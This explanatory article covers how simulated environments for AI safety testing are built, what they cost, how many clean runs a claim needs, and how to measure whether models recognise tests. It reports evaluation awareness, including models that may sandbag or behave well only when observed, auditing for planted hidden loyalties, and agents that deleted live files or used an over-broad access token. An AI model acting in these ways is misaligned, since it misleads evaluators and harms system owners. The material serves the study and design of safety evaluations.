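# Simulated environments for AI safety testing: making them more realistic and cheaper

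## What a simulated test environment is and why safety testing needs one

In AI safety testing, a simulated environment is everything an AI system perceives and acts on during a test, when the testers have invented or copied some or all of it. It may be a made-up conversation, a copy of a website, a fictitious company network or a virtual road. Developers test new systems in such environments before release, and outside evaluators do the same to check the developers' conclusions. Both want to know in advance how the system will behave in deployment, where the users and consequences are real.

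Early tests of language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, had little need for simulated environments. A tester asked a question, the model answered, and a person or a program marked the answer. The need arose with agents, which are language models that software allows to act, by reading files, running commands or sending messages, and that choose each step based on the result of the last one. An agent needs something to act on. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the subject, defines an agentic environment as a dynamic system that simulates a real-world scenario and that a model can interact with.

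### The parts of an environment

A company might want an AI agent to tidy its shared drive, which holds ten years of duplicates, abandoned drafts and forgotten folders. Before giving the agent access, the company should find out whether the agent would delete files it should keep, or open the salary file while trying to be thorough.

The agent starts with a request, such as "clear out the old project folders", and usually some standing rules, such as a ban on touching legal records. The scaffold is the software that passes these instructions to the model, offers it tools and carries out its actions. A tool is an operation the model can ask for, such as listing a folder, moving a file or sending an email. The model only produces text. The scaffold turns that text into an operation and returns the result as more text. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the developer of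 the Claude models, concludes that a test of "an agent" always tests the scaffold and the model together.

The environment also has a state, the facts it must keep consistent from step to step, such as which files exist, who may open them, and which emails have been sent. If the agent deletes a folder at its fourth step, a listing at the ninth must not show it. The test also needs something to play the other people involved, such as the colleague who answers a question about an unlabelled folder, and this is often a second language model.

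The last component is the grader, which scores the run and may be a program, a language model following written criteria, or a person. Anthropic's engineers distinguish between the transcript, which is the full record of what the agent wrote and did, and the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. A flight-booking agent may say that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Safety tests generally need both, because an agent that reads the salary file and closes it again leaves the drive unchanged. Graders also make mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" one flight-booking problem because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the answer the test's designers had expected.

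### Why testers do not use the real company

One reason to test agents in a simulated environment is that they can do real damage outside one. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who told a coding agent to work on copies of some files and leave the originals alone. One of the copies contained 614 links that looked like ordinary folders but pointed back to the live files. The agent followed them while cleaning up and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. In April 2026, another agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, in nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. That agent was supposedly working in a staging environment, a rehearsal copy of the company's systems. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* explains that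 it had found an access token with permissions far beyond its task. Both accounts come from the owners of the affected systems and don't show how common such accidents are, but they do show the damage a test on live systems could do.

Privacy is a second obstacle. The drive holds other people's contracts and sick notes, and graders, contractors and other models may read a test transcript. Li and colleagues list privacy, cost and safety among the reasons it is often infeasible to let models learn by acting in the real world.

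Testers also cannot reset a real company once it has lost a folder or its staff have answered a strange email. Models behave differently from one run to the next, so testers repeat each task, and they can only compare the repeats if every run begins from the same state. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of the environments in which developers train AI systems, describes simulation as turning catastrophic failures into "benign digital reset signals".

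Finally, a simulated environment lets testers create situations that rarely occur on their own. A tester may want a case in which a folder marked "old" holds the only copy of the accounts, and an email in the same drive contains an attacker's instruction to forward everything to an outside address. This could take years to occur on a real drive, but a tester can write it into a simulated one in an afternoon. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes "mock worlds" of this sort, made of synthetic websites, documents and emails that contain planted secrets and malicious instructions.

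### Four ways to build one

Most simulated environments for safety testing follow one of four constructions.

- A language model plays the environment. The tester describes a scenario in a few lines, and an auditor, a second model, invents the rest as the test goes along, including the user's messages and the results of tool calls. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool of this type, and its first release came with results for 14 models on 111 such short descriptions. A third model then grades the transcripts, as *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) sets out.
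- Testers run working copies of software. The target model, the one under test, uses functioning programs filled with invented data. WebArena does this with websites and OSWorld with a whole operating system, and their graders can check the database or the files afterwards.
- Developers replay recorded use. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the older model's reply and had the new model write its own.
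- A physical simulator computes the behaviour of cars or robots and their surroundings. CARLA, a driving simulator, lets testers vary weather, traffic density and the conduct of other road users.

Across the kinds of environment on this list, Li and colleagues distinguish those in which program code decides what happens next from those in which a trained model does. Code gives dependable results, but only for actions its programmers provided for. A model will produce some response to any action, even one nobody foresaw, but the response may be wrong. Builders often combine the two. When OpenAI extended its replays to coding agents, whose sessions can involve hundreds of tool calls, it considered live tools potentially dangerous and had a language model supply the tool results instead.

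### Why the test must be realistic, and why it must be cheap

Safety tests are used to predict how an AI system will behave in deployment, and the prediction is reliable only to the extent that the test resembles deployment. That resemblance can fail in two different ways.

One problem is low fidelity, where the simulation does not respond as the real thing would. For example, a deleted file reappears, or a virtual gripper holds a glass that would have slipped. Robotics has long had this problem. According to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), virtual tests typically reproduce real-world physics, human behaviour and long interactions in cluttered spaces poorly, and safety guarantees based on them often fail to hold outside the lab.

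The other problem is that the target model may recognise the test as a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, which *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) defines as the capability to distinguish evaluation from deployment. It can bias a result in either direction. A model may behave well because it thinks it is being observed, or badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. On tests of ability, it may underperform on purpose or exploit its knowledge that the task is a test.

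Models' ability to recognize tests first drew attention when Claude 3 Opus speculated during a retrieval task that somebody had planted a passage as a joke or to check its attention. EvalDetectBench has since measured this ability by showing 12 models 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asking several yes-or-no questions about where each record came from. It scored the answers by AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each developer's family did best.

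These numbers come from models answering a direct question about a finished record, which is easier than noticing a test unprompted in the middle of a task. A model that notices a test may also not act on that knowledge. How much recognition changes behaviour is in dispute. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one finding that models' behaviour changes little when they remark that they are in a test, and also a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to have recognised the evaluation. Testers cannot settle the matter by searching transcripts for such remarks, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

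Evaluation awareness does not depend only on fidelity. A perfect working copy of a file server will still look like a test if the company on it is called Example Corp and the only interesting document is named "passwords". A sloppy copy may go unnoticed if the agent never encounters the part that is wrong.

Test environments also need to be cheap, because a single run reveals little. Behaviour varies between runs, small changes in wording or setting can affect it, and a failure that occurs once in many thousands of uses will almost certainly not appear in fifty. Tests also become obsolete, so an environment that took a year to build may not stay useful for long. Anthropic notes that test material can end up in the training data of later models, and that models can improve until a test no longer measures anything of interest.

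Realism and low cost conflict mainly because realistic environments take more human labour to build. *SpecOps* (2026), which presents an automatic testing system for agents, compares two approaches. Suites in which a language model invents the scenarios allow large-scale testing with minimal human effort, but the model may make up system behaviour that no real computer would show. AgentCompany, which simulates the workflow of an entire software company, took more than 3,000 hours to design. Realism can also bring danger, because a convincing environment tends to contain working tools and real connections. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) observes that a fully realistic test without precautions may cause the harm it should help to prevent. The same paper argues that current tests are well short of full realism, and that testers could make them much more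 realistic without much more danger, for example by giving agents goals that are unlikely to hurt anyone and placing them where harm is difficult to do.

Replaying recorded conversations partly avoids the trade-off between realism and cost. OpenAI describes a one-time infrastructure cost, after which real conversations provide the realism. But the companies whose products people already use keep the most representative conversations private. Outside auditors can replay public conversations instead. When OpenAI tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the estimates were still informative, though less accurate than those from its own recent traffic. Recorded conversations also show what people asked an older model, which may differ from what they will ask the next one.

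### From emulated tools to lasting state

ToolEmu, a 2023 test suite, was an early low-cost simulated environment in which a language model stood in for the tools. When the agent asked to transfer money or delete records, the model wrote what the tool would have returned, and nothing was transferred or deleted. Testers could then see whether the agent took the risky step and which earlier step led to it. The suite has 144 test cases covering 311 tools, according to *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025), which was still using the suite. Few testers would have built working versions of that many tools. Petri extends this approach by using a language model to simulate the whole environment. Anthropic has used it in the alignment assessment, which checks for harmful tendencies, of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

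Testbed evaluation, an idea from the same period, is meant for situations where testing the model itself is unsafe or uninformative. Aerospace engineers check whether a component would survive in space by putting it in a chamber that reproduces the pressure and temperature, rather than by launching it. Similarly, AI researchers can try out a testing method on a problem that resembles the dangerous one and has a known answer. For example, to learn whether auditors could catch a deceptive model, researchers can plant a hidden behaviour in a harmless model and see whether the auditors find it.

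Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, did this with 56 models, training each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a particular country, and then not to confess it. An investigator agent questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Access to transcripts from Petri lowered it slightly, to 30.9%, though Petri's default scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage and were not designed to cover all 14 behaviours. Because the hidden behaviours are known, researchers can measure how often an investigation misses them, which they can't do with an ordinary model. The weak point is that planted behaviours may not resemble ones that arise by accident.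 The tools worked much better on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions than on models that had learned it from examples, so an accidental behaviour might be easier or harder to find than either.

Agents now work over many steps, and state has become the hard part of building an environment for them. State affects safety results as well as how realistic the environment looks. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a set of safety tests for long tasks, compared an environment in which actions had lasting effects with a text-only version of the same situations. Every model completed more unsafe actions when the effects lasted, because an early change to a file or a permission could alter what counted as safe later.

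Language models are poor at keeping track of such effects. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven leading models the complete state of a small software environment, one tool call and the tool's code, and asked for the tool's reply and the new state. The models got the state right 99 to 100% of the time when the call changed nothing, but only 10 to 23% of the time when it changed something. The marking was strict, since one wrong field failed the whole answer and some fields, such as clock times, can't be predicted without running the code. The models also had their reasoning modes switched off. However, they were given the correct starting state every time. A model that simulates an environment through a long test often has to reconstruct the state from the conversation so far, and it can silently lose changes made early on, a failure known as state drift.

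Many of these errors don't show up in the transcript. For four of the seven models, when a call changed three or more things and the model got the new state wrong, the tool's reply was still exactly right in 50 to 64% of cases. The agent being tested and a grader that sees only the transcript both read that the move succeeded, but the state of the drive no longer matches what they believe.

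## What simulations cost and how to choose a kind

Testers can avoid that sort of error by running real software, which keeps its own records. Somebody then has to build the software, fill it with believable files and keep it up to date, none of which is necessary when a model invents everything as it goes along. The costs fit into one sum. If an environment costs B to build and M in bought materials, needs U a year in upkeep for T years, and each of its N runs costs r in computing and g in grading, then

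total cost = B + M + U × T + N × (r + g)

The first three terms don't depend on the number of runs, so a copied website that costs $20,000 adds $200 to each of 100 runs but only $2 to each of 10,000. The sum leaves out the evaluator's time and access to the model, which money often can't buy.

### Building and materials

Most published prices are for environments used to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Like testing, this requires tasks, graders and copied software. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, count more than 35 companies that sell these environments. They put the price of a copied website at about $20,000 and report that OpenAI bought hundreds for ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites for its users. A buyer pays once and reuses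 the copy with later models.

Better copies cost far more. Barber and Denain gathered views from 18 people at environment vendors and AI labs. One put the cost of a good copy of a complex product, such as the workplace messaging service Slack, at around $300,000. Several agreed that each task, meaning an instruction and its grader, costs $200 to $2,000. Prices of $20,000 are rare and are for especially complex programming tasks. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five. An evaluator may need them more than a trainer does, because an environment is no longer new to a model that has trained in it.

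These prices are only a rough guide for safety testing. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that a model sometimes solves, because a model learns nothing from a task it always or never solves, whereas a safety tester may care most about a task on which the model misbehaves once in ten thousand attempts. Both need a grader that the model can't fool, and one vendor said that making one takes "many many iterations".

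Specialists do much of the work of building simulations. Vendors hire former lawyers, bankers and consultants, and a single simulated lawsuit came with more than 100 fictional documents. Turing, one of the vendors, created Cirrus Sleep, a fictional pillow manufacturer whose invented employees have salaries, workplace disputes and personal lives, according to WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) needed five months to design, build and secure the hardest simulated company network it uses for cybersecurity tests, The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports.

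Some testers will want real records rather than invented ones. Jacobs's *Slack chats and internal data from failed startups* reports that founders of failed startups receive $10,000 to $100,000 for their companies' messages, documents and code. Futurism's *Your Former Employer Is Selling Your Slacks and Emails to Train AI* gives a total of over $1 million for nearly 100 such deals, which would put the average payment near the bottom of that range. Inc. Russia reports that the data broker Micro1 pays $100,000 to $2 million for a mid-sized firm's records and sometimes sells them, frozen at a certain date, as a ready-made simulation. These payments go to the original owners, so an AI developer presumably pays the broker more.

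Buying real records brings back the privacy problem that simulated environments are meant to avoid. Google's proposed $10 million purchase of the defunct Spirit Airlines' archive covers about 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages, or less than two cents a message. More than 120 US lawmakers urged both companies to protect the former employees (IBTimes UK, *Companies Are Selling Employees' Private Slack Messages and Emails to Train AI*). Brokers remove names and identifying details, but Micro1's chief executive, Ali Ansari, admits that this isn't foolproof (Small, 2026, *Don't Delete Your Old Slack*).

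### Upkeep

A copy needs upkeep because the real product keeps changing and because models outgrow the tasks. Vendors rarely quote a price for this work. The closest available figure comes from Jerry Wu, chief executive of the vendor Halluminate, as reported by Inc. Russia. He estimates that environments must roughly double in complexity every six to eight months to keep developing the leading models, which would mean a factor of about three to four each year. Wu sells environments, so he has reason to want buyers to replace them often.

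There is independent evidence, however, that hard tests quickly become outdated. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its new network, but one solved it the first time the institute used the network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Tests of conduct may stay useful longer than tests of ability, since a more capable model doesn't necessarily behave better on a shared drive. But they also become less useful if a model learns to recognise them.

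### Computing and grading

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public project that compares agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine sets of tasks, an average of $1.84 a run. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) documents wide variation in cost. One pass through GAIA, a set of research questions that require tools, cost between $7.80 and $2,829 depending on the model, the scaffold and the amount of text produced. In a separate comparison, the cost of identical tasks differed 33-fold depending on the scaffold and other settings. Spending more didn't reliably improve scores. One agent scored 40% on a set of web tasks for $1,577, and another scored 42% for $171.

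Long tasks cost much more than the average. The median successful run on AISI's new network cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The price of the target model matters as much as the task's length. The Decoder reports that on AISI's earlier networks, an attempt that used 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A safety tester can't swap the target model for a cheaper one, but can use a cheap model for supporting roles, such as the colleague who answers the agent's questions.

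Testers have found it hard to shrink agent tests. For tests made of question lists, researchers have cut computing 100- to 200-fold and still ranked models in nearly the same order. For agent tests, the best published reduction is 2- to 3.5-fold, which comes from keeping only tasks that 30 to 70% of past attempts solved. This method preserves the ranking of models by ability, but it is of doubtful use for safety because it drops the easy tasks, and a safety tester may be looking for rare lapses on those tasks.

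Grading can be a small part of a run's cost or the largest part. PaperBench, which asks agents to reproduce research papers from scratch, has 8,316 grading criteria for 20 papers. An agent's attempt at one paper cost about $400 in model use. A small grading model added $66, and a stronger one would have added about $830, tripling the total. Human graders are expensive even for short transcripts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people were paid $115 to play test games for 90 minutes. At that rate, paying someone to read a transcript for ten minutes would cost about $13, seven times as much as the average run on the leaderboard.

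A budget for 3,000 runs of the agent that tidies a shared drive might look like this. Each figure is a midpoint or an assumption based on the prices above.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Software | One copied file-storage website | $20,000 |
| Tasks | 40 at $1,000 each | $40,000 |
| Materials | Records of one failed startup | $50,000 |
| Upkeep | Half the tasks replaced within the year | $20,000 |
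| Computing | 3,000 runs at $1.84 | $5,520 |
| Grading | One sixth of computing, as with PaperBench's small grader | $900 |
| Total | | about $136,000 |

Computing and grading make up less than 5% of this total, so the cheapest improvement would be to share the environment with other testers. If each run cost $168, computing and grading would come to about $587,000, more than four times everything else combined, and a tester should first look for a shorter task.

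### The tester's time and access

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July 2026, describes evaluators who are short of time and access to models, neither of which appears in a simulation budget. Some said they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before release. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and the developer limits its use, so they soon reach the limit and can't run large tests in the time they have.

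The median successful run on AISI's network took 15.4 hours, so a dozen runs one after another would take almost eight days. Running them in parallel avoids this delay only if the developer's cap allows it. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluator METR, told Axios that short testing windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks all result from an arrangement in which companies give access voluntarily and testers have to "stay on their good side".

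Money also limits what can be simulated. A client asked EquiStamp, a company that tests AI systems for others, to build a harder version of a popular security benchmark in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Chris Canal, its chief executive, said that his team would have to buy each flaw for $50,000 to $100,000, and that the Russian and North Korean governments push up the price. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone had built an environment around them. One AI company told Canal that its model could search the open internet for new flaws instead. That would save the purchase price, but the test would no longer be a simulation.

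*Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) estimates that the price of running a model at a given level of ability falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, while a thorough evaluation of the newest abilities may cost millions of dollars annually. Waiting therefore makes it cheaper to test for a dangerous ability, but by the time the test is cheap, the ability is also cheap for everyone to use.

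### How many clean runs a claim needs

The number of runs, N, depends on how rare a failure the tester wants to rule out. Suppose the agent tidies the simulated drive n times and never opens the salary file. Its true failure rate, p, may still be above zero. If the runs are independent, each one passes with probability 1 − p, and all of them pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

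(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, all n runs would be clean less than 5% of the time. So 3,000 clean runs support an upper bound of 1 in 1,000. The approximation is slightly cautious. For 50 clean runs it gives 6%, while the exact bound is 5.8%. The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or zero.

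The cost follows directly, since ruling out a failure ten times as rare takes ten times as many runs.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | At $0.10 a run | At $1.84 a run | At $168 a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $30 | $552 | $50,400 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $300 | $5,520 | $504,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $3,000 | $55,200 | $5 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $30,000 | $552,000 | $50 million |

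A model that failed once in 100,000 conversations and handled ten million a day would fail 100 times daily. Ten cents is a plausible price for a short exchange. At $15 per million tokens, a 1,000-token reply costs 1.5 cents, and the rest can cover the earlier conversation and a grader. For an agent run, ten cents is optimistic. An informal estimate on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put a long agent run at $0.10 to $1, and a commenter thought that the training cost based on it was too low by a factor of ten or a hundred. Time is also a limit, since 300,000 runs of 15.4 hours each would keep 1,000 parallel copies of the environment busy for more than six months.

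The formula also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. A single failure in 300,000 runs raises the 95% bound from 1 in 100,000 to roughly 1 in 63,000.

The assumption testers break most easily is that runs are independent. The budget above pays for 40 tasks, so 3,000 runs means 75 repeats of each. If chance decides whether the agent opens the salary file, the repeats are informative. But if the situation decides it, so that the agent always opens the file in some drives and never in others, testers learn little more from 3,000 runs than from 40. Even if the 40 tasks were a random sample of real situations, the bound on the share of dangerous situations would be about 7%, not 0.1%. A tester who cares about rare situations should therefore buy more tasks rather than more repeats, even though a task costs hundreds of times as much as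 a repeat.

Sampling methods that steer runs towards likely failures can do better than the rule of three. The rule is also irrelevant when the question is whether a model can do something dangerous, because one success is enough to show that it can. The best-performing model in AISI's tests broke into the network in all 12 of its attempts, and the same calculation in reverse gives 95% confidence that its success rate under those conditions was at least 78%.

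### Matching the construction to the question

Estimating how often something happens takes many cheap runs that resemble ordinary use, while finding out whether it can happen at all takes a few runs that may each be expensive. The table applies this to four common questions. Where it gives no price, the entry is a judgement based on how much model use and human work the method involves.

| Question | Construction | Build cost | Cost per run | Repeatability | Main weakness |
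|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often does ordinary misbehaviour occur? | Replay of recorded use | One-time software cost, plus access to conversations | Cents for a chat reply, much more for an agent session | High, since every model continues the same conversations | Covers only what people asked an older model |
| What does the model do under pressure? | A language model plays the environment | Lowest: a few lines per scenario | Moderate: the auditor, the target and the grader all use computing | Low, because the auditor improvises | Invented facts may contradict each other, and the result isn't a rate |
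| Can an attacker make it misbehave? | Working copy of software with planted attacks | $20,000 to $300,000 per product, plus $200 to $2,000 per task | About $2 on average for an agent | High, since testers can reset the copy | Covers only the attacks its designers thought of |
| What is the most it can do? | Large, realistic working copy with few shortcuts | Months of specialist work | Up to hundreds of dollars | High, but each run may take hours or days | A failure may reflect a poor scaffold or a small budget |

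For cars and robots, the physical simulator is the obvious choice, because the other three constructions don't calculate how objects move.

Testers can also use these kinds of simulation in sequence. A model can simulate several hundred versions of the shared-drive scenario for less than the price of one copied website. If the agent behaves badly only when the request mentions a deadline, the tester can pay for a working copy of that situation alone and measure the behavior properly. Testers may miss problems in the cheap stage, though, because an agent that behaves well with invented tools may behave badly with working ones.

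Tests with many agents are harder to place in the table. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, a call for research proposals, asks for environments that are scalable, realistic, safe and reproducible, and that come with an account of when to trust their conclusions. It acknowledges a trade-off between scale and fidelity, and suggests that smaller models trained to imitate the leading ones could be used instead. This would make each run cheaper, but researchers would have to show that the smaller models misbehave in the same way as the leading ones.

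### What AI-written environments make cheaper

Language models can now do much of the work of building environments, such as writing the code for a copied website or the emails of a fictitious company, which may make simple environments cheaper. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* argues that an environment loses value as models improve, because a lab will eventually be able to get an equally good one by having a strong model write it.

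Much of the work of creating programming tasks can be automated. SWE-rebench, a collection of programming tasks that Kourabi and Patel describe, began with 450,000 proposed changes to public software projects. A filter removed unsuitable ones, and a language model wrote the instructions for installing each remaining project. A program then ran the project's tests before and after the human programmer's fix, and accepted the task only if at least one test failed beforehand, every failing test passed afterwards and nothing else broke. This left 21,336 tasks, just under 5% of the candidates. The method can discard so many because candidates cost almost nothing and the software comes with its own tests, whereas no such test exists for whether an agent handled somebody's salary file responsibly.

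Screening real requests has become cheap too. Browser Use, which makes software for web-browsing agents, had a small model pick out user requests suitable as tasks, at about $20 per thousand found. The model agreed with the company's own labels on 77% of items, so people would still have to check the selection. The requests also contained personal data, which the company wanted to replace rather than just delete, because many of the tasks didn't depend on it.

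Checking quality remains expensive. One lab researcher told Barber and Denain that many environments are useless because "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website", meaning that they let a model write it without much inspection. Vendors said that quality control and managing contractors are harder than finding experts. Automated checks don't yet solve the problem. Li and colleagues conclude that methods for testing whether an environment works correctly are well established, but that research on measuring its fidelity, diversity and complexity has lagged behind.

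Spending too little on an environment can also waste the computing used to run it. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimate that a training task uses $2,400 of computing over its lifetime. They assume 500,000 tokens per attempt at $15 per million, 64 attempts in each training run and five training runs. They argue that spending only $100 on the task itself would waste most of that computing. They run a company that sells environments, so they benefit from this conclusion, but the same arithmetic applies to testing. By their figures, one attempt costs $7.50. A task that testers run ten times uses $75 of computing, so a rough AI-written version may be good enough. A task that they run 1,000 times uses $7,500, which justifies paying a person a few hundred dollars to check it.

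AI-written environments help most with the short testing windows that evaluators described to Axios. An evaluator with five days before a release can't commission a $300,000 copy of Slack, but can have a model write a crude one overnight and spend the next day looking for its faults. These environments don't lower the price a developer charges for running the target model or raise the cap on a shared connection. They may make both problems worse, since a tester with ten times as many scenarios needs more runs to use them.

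## Measuring whether a simulation passes for real, and whether that changes the result

An evaluator who uses a model to write hundreds of scenarios needs a quick way to tell which ones a target model would take for real use. A judge can rate each finished transcript or compare it with a real one. The evaluator can also read what the target model wrote about its situation while it worked, or examine its internal computation. These measures often disagree because each picks up something slightly different. None of them shows whether recognising the test changed what the model did, which takes a separate experiment.

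### Rating a transcript on its own

The cheapest method is to give a judge, usually a strong language model, one complete transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. Some testers ask instead for a score from 0 (certainly artificial) to 10 (certainly real). EvalDetectBench computed its AUROCs from yes-or-no questions of this kind. The method takes one model call per transcript and needs no access to the target model, so a tester can screen all two hundred scenarios in minutes.

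A judge will notice most things that look artificial, such as an email that happens to contain exactly what the agent needs. But because it is answering a direct question, as in EvalDetectBench, it notices more than an agent busy with a task would. It also reads the whole transcript, including clues that appear after the decision being tested. Cutting each transcript off just before that decision removes those clues.

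A judge can also help locate what gives a test away. UK AISI built a scaffold for testing whether models would sabotage high-stakes research. It ran tasks from real deployment through this scaffold, and models could not reliably tell the resulting transcripts from the original records. They could still recognise, to some extent, the safety scenarios that the scaffold generated. The scaffold was therefore convincing, and the remaining clues were mostly in the scenarios. Any tester with some real tasks can run the same check to decide which of the two to improve next.

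An AUROC near 0.5 can hide a problem. A model that misbehaved only when it was sure nobody was testing it would need to recognise just some real conversations with near certainty. Suppose one real conversation in five contains something no tester would think to invent, and the model recognises those conversations but guesses on the rest. Its AUROC would be 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Testers should therefore also check how many real transcripts the judge labels as real with high confidence.

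### The realism win rate

The realism win rate replaces the score with a comparison. The judge sees one test transcript and one real transcript and picks the one that looks more real. The win rate is the share of pairs, over many pairs, in which the judge picks the test transcript. A win rate of 50% means the judge can't tell them apart.

Suppose the test wins 33 of 100 pairs. The win rate, w, is 0.33, and its standard error is

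√(w × (1 − w) / n) = √(0.33 × 0.67 / 100) ≈ 0.047

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 24 to 42%. It excludes 50%, so the judge can tell the difference, and it is right two times in three. Closer cases need more than a hundred pairs. If the win rate were 45%, it would take about 400 pairs for the interval to exclude 50%.

A win rate far above 50% is no better than one far below it. If the judge picks the test as the real one nine times in ten, it has detected a consistent difference between the two sets but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. This could happen when testers tell the auditor to add typos and software warnings to its messages and it adds too many.

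If a judge scored every transcript on one consistent scale and always picked the higher-scoring one, the win rate would be 1 − AUROC. EvalDetectBench's AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.89 would then correspond to win rates of 11 to 24%. In practice, judges don't apply one consistent scale, which makes the win rate fragile.

Researchers demonstrated this in 2026 with ten test transcripts generated with Petri. In five, a coding assistant learned that a newer model was about to replace it. In the other five, it discovered a system monitoring its actions. The researchers paired each transcript with ten real technical conversations from WildChat and asked two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to rank each pair three times in each order. Both judges favoured whichever transcript came second. Sonnet 4.5 picked the test 30 to 43 percentage points more often when it came second, and Opus 4.5 7 to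 9 points more often. Sonnet 4.5 described one transcript as an obvious construction when it came first and as ordinary research work when it came second.

The same judges then scored transcripts one at a time from 0 to 10. No test transcript had a higher average score than any real one, which predicts a win rate of 0%. In the paired comparisons, averaged over both orders, the win rate was 4 to 7% with Opus 4.5 and 28 to 45% with Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 therefore separated the two sets completely when it scored transcripts singly, but picked the wrong one from a pair about a third of the time.

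It isn't clear which of these results is closer to what testers want to know. A target model in the middle of a task has nothing to compare its situation with, which favours the single scores. But both methods ask the judge whether the situation is real, which nobody has asked the target model. The experiment was small, with two judges from one developer and ten real conversations. The test transcripts were also longer than the real ones, so the judges may have relied partly on length.

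To correct for order effects, testers should show every pair in both orders and report the two figures separately as well as their average. A judge might pick the test in 15% of pairs when it comes first and 51% when it comes second. The average is the 33% from the earlier example, but a tester who always showed the test second would report 51% and conclude that the judge couldn't tell which was the test. Testers should also collect single scores, because the gap between those and the paired results remained after the researchers balanced the order.

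Several other precautions cost little:

- Match the real transcripts to the test transcripts in topic and length, and check that both or neither contain standing instructions to the model. WildChat conversations have none and Petri's do, so a judge could sort the two on that alone.
- Include some pairs in which both transcripts are real. Any preference for the second one is then pure position bias.
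- Name the judge. The same ten transcripts did about six times better with Sonnet 4.5 than with Opus 4.5, so a win rate without a named judge means very little.

The confidence interval for the win rate also needs care, because repeated comparisons of one transcript aren't independent, just as repeated runs of one task aren't. The experiment's 300 comparisons for each scenario came from only five test transcripts. Resampling whole transcripts gives a safer interval. The tester draws five transcripts at random from the five, allowing repeats, and recalculates the win rate. After doing this a thousand times, the tester takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Even this interval is rough with so few transcripts.

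Researchers can still use the win rate to compare two ways of writing tests, as long as the judge and the real transcripts stay the same. People can also act as judges, but they cost much more.

### Remarks in the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the reasoning sometimes contains a remark that the user might be testing them. Testers usually use another model to find these remarks, and they report the share of runs that contain one. Unlike a judge's opinion, the remarks come from the target model itself, during the test and without prompting.

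The share of runs in which a model says it may be in a test is a lower bound on how often it suspects one, because it may not write down its suspicion. Too few runs can also make the count low. If a scenario draws such a remark in 2% of runs, a single run will miss it 98% of the time, and 100 runs will miss it 13% of the time. A remark also doesn't always mean that the model believes it is being tested. Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, sometimes raises the possibility of a test and then decides that the request is genuine.

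The auditor can also lower the measured rate of suspicion. Petri's auditor may rewind a conversation and try another approach, often because the target has refused or voiced suspicion, so one run can contain several branches. If the target suspects a test on the first three branches but not on the fourth, scoring only the last branch gives a suspicion rate of 0%, while averaging over all four gives 75%. Testers should report the average, or at least whether suspicion arose on any branch.

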